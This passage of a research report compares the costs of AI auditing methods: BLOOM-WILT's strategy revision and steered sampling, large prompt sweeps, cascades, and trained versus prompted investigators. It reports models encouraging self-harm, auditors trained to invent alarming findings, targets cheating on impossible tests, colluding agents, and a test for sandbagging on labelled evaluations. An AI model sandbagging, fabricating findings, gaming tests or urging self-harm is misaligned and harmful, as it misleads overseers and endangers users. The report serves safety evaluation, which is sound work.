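An auditor can learn from earlier attempts without any change to its weights, which is a middle option between training it and simply prompting it. BLOOM-WILT, the extension of Bloom, runs each scenario several times. After each round, the auditor sees some of its earlier conversations and their scores, then writes a new opening message and a strategy for the next attempt.

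BLOOM-WILT also changes how the target chooses its words. At each step, it calculates the target's usual probabilities for the next token, and its probabilities when instructions and a few opening words push it towards the behaviour. It then samples from a mixture of the two, excluding any token that the target would ordinarily be very unlikely to choose. This is meant to find bad answers that the target could plausibly have written, without waiting for them to appear by chance.

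The tests covered eight behaviours in four small open-weight models of about 3 or 4 billion parameters each. They used 100 scenarios per behaviour and three turns per conversation. BLOOM-WILT beat the ordinary Bloom auditor in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, using the same amount of compute. The table shows how strongly Qwen3.5-4B encouraged self-harm under different methods, as a percentage of the judge's maximum score.

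| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One ordinary conversation per scenario | 23.5% |
| Best of several ordinary conversations | 51.0% |
| Adding an optimised string of text to the auditor's message | 31.7% |
| Revising the auditor's strategy between rounds | 66.2% |
| Changing how the target samples its answer | 99.5% |
| Revising the strategy and changing the sampling | 100.0% |

Every row except the top one used the same amount of compute. Repeating the conversation and keeping the best attempt more than doubled the score and comfortably beat the optimised string of text. Revising the strategy added another 15 percentage points, from 51% to 66%. But most of the total gain came from the repeated sampling, which needs the target's token probabilities. For a closed model that returns only text, a realistic hope is the 15-point gain from revising the strategy.

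The score of 100% also doesn't show how often users would see the behaviour, though a developer can use a transcript of the behaviour to diagnose a fault or train a monitor. The answers were at least as probable, token by token, as those from ordinary repeated conversations, but a few unlikely word choices near the start can lead the model to an answer it would otherwise hardly ever give. If two models both score 100%, the result can't show which is safer.

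The search was cheap. One test of 800 ordinary conversations, run in eight rounds, took about 50 minutes on two older GPUs. Even at $2.40 per GPU-hour, that comes to $4 for one behaviour in one target, or $128 for all 32 combinations. The GPU time for training Transluce's investigator cost up to $690, enough to search for about 170 behaviours this way. Large targets would cost more to search, and spending more wouldn't remove the method's other limits. The scenarios can be contrived, the search misses any strategy the auditor doesn't generate, and mixing in the pushed version of the target achieves little if that version still refuses.

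Longer conversations were also a better use of compute than more rounds. The 235-turn Petri audits likewise elicited more misbehaviour, though they were somewhat less realistic.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tests a trained investigator against a prompted agent on the same budget. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) comes closest. Its fine-tuned auditor got far more harmful compliance than Petri did from the same target, but the two auditors also had different surrounding software and different aims, and their costs weren't matched. Rahn and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with prompted search, but counted queries rather than total cost. BLOOM-WILT was compared with other methods at matched compute, but none of them was a trained investigator.

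Trained and prompted auditors are hard to compare, partly because they usually have different tasks. Li and colleagues' investigator starts with a description of the behaviour, while the agents in AuditBench didn't know what they were looking for. A fair test would give both auditors the same list of descriptions, the same targets and a judge that neither had trained against, then count the valid, distinct findings.

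A sensible budget for each auditor, including any training, would be $4,730, the cost at which the two approaches break even in the main example. With roughly 473 findings per auditor, a difference of about 13% would be distinguishable from chance, not counting variation between training runs.

The test also needs an untrained copy of the small investigator, because the trained one could win simply by being small and cheap to run. A prompted agent that revises its strategy between rounds would be a good fourth auditor to include. Four budgets of $4,730, plus two more training runs with their own prompts to see how much luck matters, would cost about $28,000 per target before salaries. That is slightly more than the estimated cost of building a first investigator.

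The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a distinct finding. An investigator that keeps repeating one successful accusation, as Huang and colleagues' did, might win easily if repeats count separately, but finish with a single finding if they don't.

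## When do cheap, large sweeps beat a few thorough audits?

A sweep beats a few thorough audits when its price advantage is larger than the audits' advantage in hit rate. If a query costs a hundredth as much as an audit, the sweep is the better choice as long as an audit is less than a hundred times as likely to succeed as a query. This matters most for rare behaviours, where even a good auditor may need many attempts.

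### How many samples a rare behaviour takes

Suppose a target shows some behaviour in a share $p$ of its answers. The chance that $n$ independent answers all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a team needs to bring that down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the team needs about 300,000 answers, which cost $3,000 at one cent each and $300,000 at a dollar each.

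A team that finds no instance of a behaviour in $n$ answers can be 95% confident that its rate is below $3/n$. Petri's default run has about 170 audits, so even if all of them tested the same behaviour and found nothing, the team could only rule out rates above 1.8%.

The single $p$ used so far is an average over prompts. Jones and colleagues instead work with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that that query produces the behaviour. They use the largest probabilities in a small test to forecast what will happen over orders of magnitude more queries, so a team can sometimes estimate a risk without running the full sweep.

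The best way to divide samples among prompts also depends on more than the average rate. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 produces the behaviour 1% of the time and all the others never do, which again averages 1 in 100,000. Sampling one answer to each of 300,000 different prompts has a 95% chance of catching it. Sampling 1,000 answers to each of 300 prompts costs the same but has only a 26% chance, because the 300 prompts probably don't include one that produces the behaviour. A sweep for unknown faults should therefore use as many different prompts as possible.

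### Price against hit rate

A good agent, however, reads the target's answers and steers the conversation instead of sampling at random, which might raise the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. It would then need 300 audits. At a dollar each, they would cost $300, a tenth of the sweep's price.

A sweep beats the agent only if its price advantage exceeds the agent's advantage in hit rate. The same condition applies to a trained investigator whose training the team has already paid for. In the example, an audit costs 100 times as much as a query but succeeds 1,000 times as often, so the agent costs less per success. The next table keeps the sweep at $3,000 and changes only how much the steering helps.

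| Agent's hit rate | Audits for a 95% chance | Cost of the audits | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $300,000 | Sweep |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $30,000 | Sweep |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $300 | Agent |

One cent is also a low price for a query. The break-even example used 5 cents, which includes a decent judge. At that price, the sweep would cost $15,000, and an agent would only have to succeed 20 times as often to match it. If the sweep's prompts come from a trained investigator, the team also has to reach the break-even volume to recover the cost of training the investigator.

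Nobody seems to have measured how much steering helps with a behaviour this rare. Measuring the starting rate alone would take hundreds of thousands of samples. Steering probably helps a lot when the behaviour builds up over a conversation, and very little when an odd detail of a prompt triggers it, because an agent has no particular reason to try that detail.

Unlike a success rate under steering, a sweep of realistic prompts can also estimate how often users will see the behaviour, at least for users who resemble the ones in the prompts.

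### WeirdChat

*WeirdChat*, which Transluce released in July 2026, shows how much a large automated search can find in current models. It contains 1,300 patterns and 175,000 transcripts, each starting from a single user prompt, from six open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6.

It's hard to imagine anyone writing a seed instruction for some of these behaviors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, and Inkling made a sexual suggestion when asked about cleaning grout. Others are far more serious. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told a user whose medical bills were ruining his family that he should end his life.

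Chowdhury and colleagues used a black-box and a white-box search. The black-box search was a simple sweep that generated and tested a large number of prompts, and it needed only the target's answers. The white-box search used access to the target itself to evolve prompts towards a chosen behaviour. An evolutionary search typically alters its prompts, keeps the variants that come closest to that behaviour and alters those again, so each round starts with better prompts than the last. White-box search therefore raises the hit rate without any conversation with the target, but an outside auditor can't use it on a closed model.

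The judge was Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model that was also one of the targets. A judge of this size is cheap enough for a sweep. The human work went into refining its rubrics of yes/no questions, which takes the same effort no matter how many transcripts the judge processes.

After collecting the successful transcripts, the researchers grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many new answers to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. They needed new samples because a sweep selects prompts that succeeded, some of them by chance. If the transcripts were spread evenly, each pattern would have about 135. That is plenty to estimate the rate of a behaviour that appears in half of the answers, but a single hit in 135 is consistent with any rate from about 0.02% to 4%.

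Another model then compared entries by how surprising or dangerous they were, which gave each pattern an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Reading one transcript from every pattern would take about 108 hours at five minutes each, so a ranking is useful even without duplicates.

The main text of the announcement gives no costs and doesn't mention training an investigator. *WeirdChat* is therefore good evidence for large searches, but not for trained investigators in particular. At the 4.9 cents assumed earlier for one answer and its judging, 175,000 transcripts would cost about $8,600, or under $7 per pattern. The actual cost could be higher, because this estimate leaves out prompts that failed, or much lower, because a team can run all of these models on its own machines.

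### A sweep made of conversations

Sweeps can use multi-turn conversations as well as single prompts. In August 2026, Transluce published an evaluation of how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis, with over 50,000 simulated conversations and over a million messages. It covered 77 model variants from eight developers, 157 simulated users and 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

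That comes to about 650 conversations per variant, or roughly four for each simulated user. Most of the volume paid for breadth, since many of the behaviours weren't rare at all. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69–82% of the simulated conversations, while the newest models did so in 2–36%, depending on the model. A few dozen conversations would show a difference that large. But at a true rate of 20%, 650 independent conversations give a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is enough to compare models that are fairly close. (Repeating the same users makes the real margin somewhat wider.)

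Transluce also found almost no cases of newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide. If 650 conversations with one variant contained no such case, the $3/n$ rule would put its rate below about 0.5%. Thousands of people could still encounter the behaviour at a rate that low, though the rate among ordinary users should be lower because many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases.

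The conversations average 20 messages, or about ten turns. Under the assumptions used for Petri, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the simulated user and target and Claude Opus 5.5 reading each transcript once, each conversation would cost about 35 cents, or roughly $18,000 for all 50,000. The judging could easily cost more than that, because Transluce released over a million judging results, about 20 per conversation. But the conversations only have to be generated once, so a team that later thinks of a fifteenth behaviour can search the same transcripts and pay only for the judging.

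Prompted agents already work at a similar scale. For its Bloom evaluations, Anthropic ran three sets of 100 conversations for each of the 64 combinations of model and behaviour, or 19,200 in total. With 300 conversations per combination, it had a 95% chance of seeing any behaviour that occurs in 1% of conversations. So in practice, evaluators often have to decide how long each conversation should be rather than choose between a sweep and an audit.

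### Cascades

A team can also use a sweep to decide where to spend money on audits. In a cascade, a cheap first pass examines everything and sends only the suspicious cases to a more expensive auditor. Suppose a team runs 100,000 queries at one cent each, the first pass flags 1% of them, and each follow-up costs a dollar:

$$100{,}000 \times \$0.01 + 1{,}000 \times \$1 = \$2{,}000$$

Auditing all 100,000 cases at a dollar each would cost $100,000.

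*sharetrawl*, a Hugging Face dataset of chatbot conversations, used a cascade to label 243,997 of them for harm. A cheap model, GLM-5.3 Flash, flagged anything that looked at all suspicious, and Claude Opus 4.8 then scored the flagged conversations from 0 to 100. Opus gave a score of at least 50 to 14,998 conversations, or 6.15% of the 243,997.

A cascade can miss harmful conversations because nobody rechecks what the first pass rejects. To test for this, *sharetrawl* had Opus score 2,000 rejected conversations, and only one turned out to be harmful. At that rate, the cheap model would have missed about 115 harmful conversations, under 1% of the total, even if it had rejected every conversation that Opus didn't flag. The confidence interval allows for as many as 640, or 4%. Neither figure accounts for Opus's own mistakes.

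Checking a sample of rejected cases hardly works for rare behaviours. If 100,000 cases contain ten real ones and the first pass misses one of them, a sample of 2,000 rejected cases has only about a 2% chance of including it. A team would do better to plant known examples of the behaviour among the queries and count how many the first pass catches.

Some harmful answers are also hard to detect in a cheap first pass. The Qwen answer that told a user to end his life then gave a crisis line and urged him to see a therapist, so a filter that treated crisis lines as a sign of safety would have missed it. According to Axios' *Study*, helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same response.

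### False alarms

Suppose that ten of the 100,000 answers really show the behaviour, and that the first-pass judge catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag nine real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so only 9 of roughly 1,009 flags, or 0.9%, are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of cases is real, the judge catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then the share of flags that are real is

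$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

In *sharetrawl*, where 6.15% of conversations are harmful, about 85% of the same judge's flags would be correct. A judge can therefore work well on a common problem and still be close to useless on a rare one.

Having people check all 1,009 flags at five minutes each would take 84 hours and cost $8,400 at $100 an hour, over four times as much as the whole cascade. If the follow-up audits also catch 90% of real cases and wrongly confirm 1% of false ones, about 18 flags will be left, eight of them real. A person can check those in an hour and a half.

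This only works if the follow-up makes different mistakes from the first pass. *WeirdChat*'s first self-harm rubric counted ice on the skin as self-harm, so a second judge using that rubric would have repeated the error every time. Resampling wouldn't have helped either, because the target would keep recommending ice and the judge would keep flagging it.

Lowering the false-alarm rate usually helps the budget more than catching a few more real cases. Cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the cascade's cost from $2,009 to $1,109 and leaves about 109 flags. Raising the share of real cases caught from 90% to 99% would add about one finding.

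Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is realistic depends on the question. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots in high-risk mental health conversations, compared an automated judge with clinicians. The judge matched the clinicians' consensus 82.5% of the time on how severe a patient's risk was, and 99.0% of the time on five of the more clear-cut questions. Pairs of clinicians agreed with each other less often (75.3% and 92.3%), so some of the disagreement comes from the questions themselves. The judge's 17.5% disagreement on severity includes misses as well as false alarms, but it leaves plenty of room for a false-alarm rate above 1%. At 5%, the cascade would produce about 5,000 flags and cost $6,000.

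Training can make false alarms more common. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models with planted behaviours. Under the simplest rewards, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same target worked better, but the researchers still had to include targets with nothing planted to keep false positives low. False positives matter even more in a sweep than in a single audit, because nearly every case has nothing to find.

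### Why one investigator runs out of findings

Even with a perfect judge, a sweep by one trained investigator gradually stops finding anything new. The investigator's weights are fixed after training, so it draws every prompt for a given description from the same distribution, which training has often narrowed to a few tricks.

Suppose an investigator can find 100 distinct faults in a target. Ten easy faults account for 90% of its successes, in equal shares, and the other 90 share the remaining 10%. If each prompt costs 5 cents and 1% of prompts succeed, each success costs $5 on average.

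| Successes so far | Total spent | Distinct findings | Cost of each new finding since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50 | 7 | $7 |
| 100 | $500 | 19 | $36 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | 70 | $88 |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | 100 | $1,500 |

A team can tell when to stop by counting the findings that have appeared exactly once. Dividing that count by the number of successes so far gives the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be a new finding. In this example, about 33 findings would have appeared only once after 1,000 successes, so roughly 3.3% of further successes would be new and each new finding would cost about $150.

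Beyond that point, changing the search makes more sense than extending it. The team could give the investigator new descriptions, train another one with a bonus for unfamiliar prompts, as Li and colleagues did, or use a different method, as Chowdhury and colleagues did with their two kinds of search. A prompted agent also repeats itself if it always gets the same seed, but writing a new seed takes minutes, while training a new investigator takes hours.

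Before paying for a full sweep, a team can group the auditor's prompts by strategy to see whether the auditor has settled on one or two. Rosu and Wang had a small model summarise the auditor's strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts, then sorted the summaries into 14 types to see how the mix changed during training. A few hundred transcripts should be enough for a team's check.

### What single prompts miss

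Some behaviours don't appear in answers to single prompts, however much is spent on running them. Delusions, for example, can develop over weeks of chatting. Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds* describes an experiment by psychologists and psychiatrists at the City University of New York and King's College London. They invented a user called Lee, who was at first curious whether the world is a simulation and became more convinced as the chatbot encouraged him. They then tested five chatbots with none, some or all of the earlier conversation. A sweep of fresh prompts covers only the case with no history.

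A team can add a conversation history to each prompt. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, a 100,000-token history adds 20 cents to a query, or about a cent if many queries share the history and the provider has cached it. But the replies in the history come from another model, and the target may react differently to them than to its own. The sweep also doesn't show whether the target would have encouraged Lee in the first place.

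Tools cause a similar problem. Without tools, a chatbot can only describe deleting a database. Anthropic notes that developers are giving models more tools and more permission to act without human input, and cites its own Project Vend, in which an AI agent runs a shop in an office. A bad decision by such an agent may depend on what it bought or promised many steps earlier. To test for such decisions, an auditor has to simulate the shop and keep the simulation consistent, so a query costs nearly as much as an audit.

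### Repeatable tests and confidential data

Small models have some advantages that don't depend on price. A team that downloads an investigator's weights can use the same auditor for years, while the owner of a commercial model can change or withdraw it. If the auditor changes between two tests and a target's failure rate rises from 5% to 8%, the team can't tell whether the target or the auditor caused the difference.

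For single prompts, a team could get the same benefit by saving and resending them. Fixed weights matter more when the auditor has to respond to what the target writes, since a saved script can't do that. Either test becomes less useful if the target's developer trains against it, so a team would then need to add new prompts or a new investigator alongside the old one.

A small model can also run on an organisation's own computers, as SimpleAudit's models can, which helps when the data is confidential. Transluce wanted its simulated users to resemble real people, but Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic sent it anonymised patterns from users' chats rather than the conversations themselves. A hospital could have a local model read its patients' conversations and write test prompts based on them, without sending either to an outside company. The target would also have to run locally, or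 the prompts would still leave the hospital's computers.

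## Will better general models make trained investigators obsolete?

Better general models will probably outperform today's trained investigators, but that isn't a reason to stop training new ones. A developer can repeat the training on a better starting model, and better general models also improve the judge and the training data. Trained investigators are more likely to become obsolete if a small general model becomes so capable that training adds little to it.

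### The bitter lesson

The argument that training is wasted effort draws on *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

His explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. The supply hardly changes during one research project, so researchers improve their systems by building in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and a simpler method with far more computation overtakes their systems.

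A chess program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, when most computer chess researchers were trying to encode human understanding of the game. Programs that combined search with learning from self-play had similar success in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve indefinitely as computation grows.

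Applied to auditing, the argument runs:

1. Methods that use growing computation overtake methods that rely on human knowledge.
2. A prompted agent gains from that growth whenever its owner replaces the underlying model.
3. A trained investigator doesn't gain, because training fixes its weights.
4. General models improve fast enough to overtake an investigator before it has repaid its training.

If all four claims are true, a team should write good instructions and wait for the next model. The historical claim is fairly well supported, but it doesn't obviously favour prompting, and the other three are each only partly true.

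### Training is also a way to use computation

Training an investigator is a form of learning, one of the two methods that Sutton recommends. Li and colleagues' investigator learned to use a question about a matador's cues to get the target to say that red angers bulls, because training rewarded prompts that worked. People chose the reward, the judge and the weight on natural wording, but they supplied no strategies.

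In *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of Transluce, argues that the bitter lesson supports trained investigators. He says performance on a task depends mainly on data and computation, and auditing can produce plenty of data because bad behaviour is hard to find but much easier to check. A judge can therefore reward millions of attempts without a person reading them. He also argues against waiting for general models, because they won't be superhuman auditors until they are superhuman at everything else, "which is too late".

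Steinhardt's main evidence comes from a different task. Transluce fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to describe what makes individual neurons in a language model fire, and it did better than GPT-4, which was probably at least ten times larger. This shows that a small specialist can beat a bigger generalist. However, general models get little training on neuron activity, so the specialist had a lot to gain. Elicitation uses ordinary language, which general models are trained on in enormous quantities. GPT-4 also dates from 2023. Steinhardt accepts that the specialist probably learned to exploit its scoring method a little, although spot checks by hand suggested that its higher-scoring descriptions were better.

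A specialist does have one advantage in elicitation, because its training includes thousands of answers from the particular target it will audit. A general model can't get this from internet text, and if it was released before the target, it has to learn about the target during the conversation.

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scaling keeps beating other approaches but asks which problems it suits. For auditing, the limit is probably where judges stop being reliable. One reader of Steinhardt's essay gave the example of code that cheats on its task well enough to fool expert programmers. Steinhardt hopes that such questions break down into simpler ones that a model can check, but this hasn't been shown. If he is wrong, it would be a bigger problem for training than for prompting, because an investigator needs thousands of correct scores to learn. A prompted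 agent can run an audit without any scores, and an expert could then spend a day checking the one transcript that matters.

### What a new model improves and what it doesn't

Replacing the model in a prompted agent often does help. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 produced more realistic audits of coding agents than Claude Haiku 4.5 in every condition they tried. *How good are slop-vestigators?* reports a similar pattern in a task closer to detective work. It tested how well AI agents could reproduce an investigation into a swarm of OpenAI agents that had colluded through a message board. Stronger general models did better, as did agents with more time, and the best covered up to 51% of the findings. (These agents were reading records of an incident, so the result says little about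 eliciting new behaviour.)

But a prompted agent also depends on its instructions, seeds and tools. Petri's contain a great deal of human knowledge, and they stay the same when the model is replaced. Anthropic found that early auditors gave the target imaginary tools with vague names such as "analyze_documents", so it changed the instructions to favour familiar ones like web search and email. For the second version, researchers edited the existing seeds by hand, adding specific names and places and moving opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation. Anthropic reports that this sometimes backfired because the opportunities became so subtle that some targets missed them.

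The part built most by hand is the library that Kissane and colleagues made to stop audits from looking like tests. It contains real system prompts, tools and codebases, along with indexes and usage tips, and the auditor has tools for searching it. Like Ahlqvist and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues measured realism by asking a model to pick the real transcript from a pair. If an audit were indistinguishable from real use, the model would pick it half the time.

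They ran 50 audits with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both auditor and target. Each asked the target to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. The library raised the audits' average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario where the target learned that it was about to be shut down, the win rate stayed near zero with the library alone. Rewriting the seed by hand raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library to the new seed raised it to 19.3%. The library didn't improve audits of ordinary chat.

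More realism also didn't produce more findings. In the impossible-test scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often with the library as without it. The findings may still be more trustworthy, but a team that judges the library by the number of findings would have gained nothing from paying for it. If filling the directory took 24 hours at $100 an hour, it cost about as much as training an investigator.

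So Sutton's lesson applies to the hand-built parts of both kinds of auditor, and prompted agents probably have more of them. Developers of prompted agents are already replacing some of these parts with computation. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, users can now describe a behaviour in a sentence or two and have models write the seeds and the scoring dimensions. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, which summarises Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, criticises resource libraries because each gives a one-off improvement and someone has to gather the material for each set of tasks. Its alternative is to have the auditor draft and revise its actions, which works for any seed and improves with more computation.

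The method improves slowly with more computing, though. Each time the computing budget was multiplied by the same factor, the win rate rose by a roughly constant amount, and even the best audits stayed below 50%. The method also depends on honest answers from the target about which draft looks most real, and a deceptive target might not give them.

It is better to copy some human-made material than to have a model imitate it. Dish, the add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, takes the system prompt and tools from the target's real software. It needs access to that software, but not a strong auditor or a hand-picked library.

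There is also a case for adding more structure by hand. Petri's auditor improvises its scenarios differently on every run. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that this makes repeated runs of the same scenario hard to compare, and proposes specifying the environment in advance. A better model would also improvise differently each time, so it wouldn't solve this problem.

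### Repeating the training

An investigator's weights stay fixed after training, but the developer still has the code, the judge and the list of behaviours. When a better small model comes out, the developer can run the same training on it for about $2,400 at the prices used in the break-even example. Changing models takes some work with a prompted agent too, because its owner has to check that the old instructions suit the new model.

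Better general models help with training too. They write more varied descriptions of behaviour and, as judges, make fewer mistakes that the investigator can exploit. A better starting model may also need less training, although it makes prompted investigators better too. If a model can already find most problems without training, training can't add much. Li and colleagues saw something like this with misconceptions, where the later stages of training added little.

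A trained investigator also doesn't have to spend the same small amount of computation on every prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that future investigators could reason before writing, try several prompts and call tools, as prompted agents do. Each prompt would then take more computation, but the investigator would benefit from extra computation during the audit as well as during training.

Burzyński and colleagues suggest another reason to train an investigator on many behaviours at once: learning to elicit the easy ones can help it elicit the hard ones. That would make training more useful as the list of behaviours grows, whereas the prompted agent needs at least one new seed for each new behaviour.

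### Specialists in other fields

In medicine, a specialized model lost its lead to a general one within a year. In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model with extra medical training, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Later that year, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported a score of 90.2% for GPT-4 with no extra medical training. That result relied on an elaborate prompting system that looked up similar questions, asked for written reasoning and combined several answers. The prompting system's advantage lasted only months longer than Med-PaLM 2's had. In *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), several of the same researchers found that even without most of the system, OpenAI's o1-preview did better than GPT-4 had with it, and that giving o1-preview solved examples could make it worse.

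A better general model therefore outperformed both the special training and the special prompting. Developers of prompted agents have as much reason to worry about this as developers of trained investigators do. The comparison is imperfect because medical exams test knowledge that is widely available in text, whereas the faults of a new target aren't.

Small specialist models have lasted longer as classifiers, which sort text into categories. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models in Text Classification* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compared small fine-tuned models with larger ones that had only instructions, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus. The small models consistently did better at tasks such as identifying emotions and political positions. They had been trained on labelled examples of the exact distinction the researchers wanted, while the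 larger models had to infer it from a description.

More recent evidence from auditing is mixed. Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, compared a trained model of only 146 million parameters with a frontier judge. Both read the same 720 chatbot replies, half of them from chatbots told to flatter the user, foster dependence or invent memories. The bad behaviour appeared in about 61% of the replies from those chatbots, so Shin asked both whether a reply came from a chatbot with bad instructions and whether it showed the bad behaviour.

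Each score below is the chance that a model ranks a random positive reply above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Question and answer format | Small trained model | Frontier judge |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot have bad instructions? Judge answers yes or no | 0.804 | 0.718 |
| Did the behaviour appear? Judge answers yes or no | 0.690 | 0.811 |
| Did the chatbot have bad instructions? Judge gives a confidence score | 0.804 | 0.834 |
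| Did the behaviour appear? Judge gives a confidence score | 0.690 | 0.958 |

The small model did better in only one comparison, and its lead disappeared once the judge could also give a graded answer. In the last two rows, the judge also got a question written for the purpose. The frontier judge was well ahead at telling whether the behaviour appeared, which is the question that matters most to an auditor. Part of that lead may exist because another frontier model had set the correct answers by deciding which replies showed the behaviour.

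The small model still caught cases that the judge missed. Flagging every reply that either one flagged raised the share of bad replies caught from 72% to 88%, but it also raised the share of harmless replies wrongly flagged from 0.4% to 25%. A sweep of 100,000 replies would produce about 25,000 false alarms.

Others have tried small judges to save money. *2B scoring model flags out of domain misalignment* reports one person's test of a 2-billion-parameter scoring model, motivated partly by the expense of frontier judges and partly because outsiders can't fully check their origins. *A cheap specialist judge gets used by agents* gave a prompted auditor a small trained judge as a tool, in the hope that agents would use it, tell bad models from good ones more reliably and spend less. The agents used it, but it fell short of the other two aims. Both experiments are weak evidence about investigators,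 because they are small and informal and because it is easier to specialise in classifying text than in eliciting it.

### Falling prices

General models are getting cheaper as well as better. Epoch AI (2025), in *LLM Inference Prices Have Fallen Rapidly but Unequally Across Tasks*, estimated that the price of reaching a given test score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They also noted that much of the improvement in top scores had come from models that cost more to run, so a team that always uses the newest model may not spend any less.

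In the main break-even example, a finding costs $10 with the prompted agent and $5 with the trained investigator. Suppose the agent's cost falls steadily and the investigator's stays at $5. The agent catches up when its cost has halved, which takes about five months at a fivefold fall per year and under four months at a tenfold fall. If the team makes findings at a constant rate, the saving on each one shrinks from $5 to zero over that period. To repay the $2,364 of training before the agent catches up, the team needs

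$$\frac{\$2{,}364 \times \ln 2}{\$5 \times (1 - \ln 2)} \approx 1{,}070$$

findings. The speed of the fall has dropped out of the formula, so it determines only the deadline. A team would have to make about 210 findings a month at the slower rate of decline, and nearly 300 at the faster one. With a prompted agent that would mean 2,000 to 3,000 audits a month, so only a large audit programme could do it.

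But this is unfair to the trained investigator, because its costs would fall too. Nearly all of the $5 pays for the target and the judge, which the prompted agent also uses. The next table shows the results of changing one price at a time while keeping the original yields.

| Change | Finding by prompted agent | Finding by trained investigator | Break-even, in findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | $5.00 | 473 |
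| All prices halve, including training | $5.00 | $2.50 | 473 |
| All prices halve except training | $5.00 | $2.50 | 946 |
| Judging costs half as much | $8.50 | $3.05 | 434 |
| The general auditor costs a tenth as much | $6.40 | $5.00 | 1,689 |
| The general auditor is free | $6.00 | $5.00 | 2,364 |

If all prices fall together, the trained investigator keeps its two-to-one advantage and the break-even point stays the same. The break-even point moves when the prompted agent's auditor gets cheaper relative to everything else, which happens as frontier models approach the price of small ones. Currently, without caching and excluding the judge, a Petri audit with Claude Fable 5.2 as auditor and target costs roughly 80 times as much as one with Claude Haiku 5.5 in both roles.

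In this example, the trained investigator would keep its advantage even if the prompted general auditor were free, because the many answers that auditor needs from the target would still cost money. Doubling the prompted auditor's yield could eliminate the advantage by lowering its cost per finding to $5. Higher yields therefore threaten trained investigators more than lower auditor prices do. The exception is a target that performs long tasks, where the investigator is already at a disadvantage.

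A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a cheaper audit, either. If a new model cost half as much per token as Claude Sonnet 5.5 but wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning every turn, the reasoning alone would cost about $1.50 over a 30-turn audit that now costs 81 cents, so a team has to remeasure the cost per finding for each new auditor.

Cheaper general models could also make trained investigators obsolete. If this year's small model is as good as last year's frontier model, a team can prompt it and get much of the saving a trained investigator offers, without any training. Nobody knows whether training small models to investigate improves them less as the models get better.

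### Training a large model to audit

The dispute would largely disappear if developers trained strong general models specifically for auditing. Rosu and Wang took a step in this direction by training Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small by Anthropic's standards but is a capable general model that could also audit with instructions alone.

Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* sets out a much bigger plan, which is to train a model on the results of a vast number of small experiments on a target, each written as a computer program. Steinhardt (2026) presented the plan in a September talk, *Oversight Foundation Models*.

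In one example, the program tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It prompts Claude Opus 4.8 to write tasks that fit a description, such as moderately difficult coding problems. It gives each task to the target twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once unlabelled. A cheaper model, Qwen3-32B, rates the answers out of 10, and the program records whether the unlabelled answers scored at least 1.5 points higher. The model in training is given that result and has to predict the description of the tasks. After practising on enough programs, it should be able to tell an auditor which kinds of task make the target sandbag.

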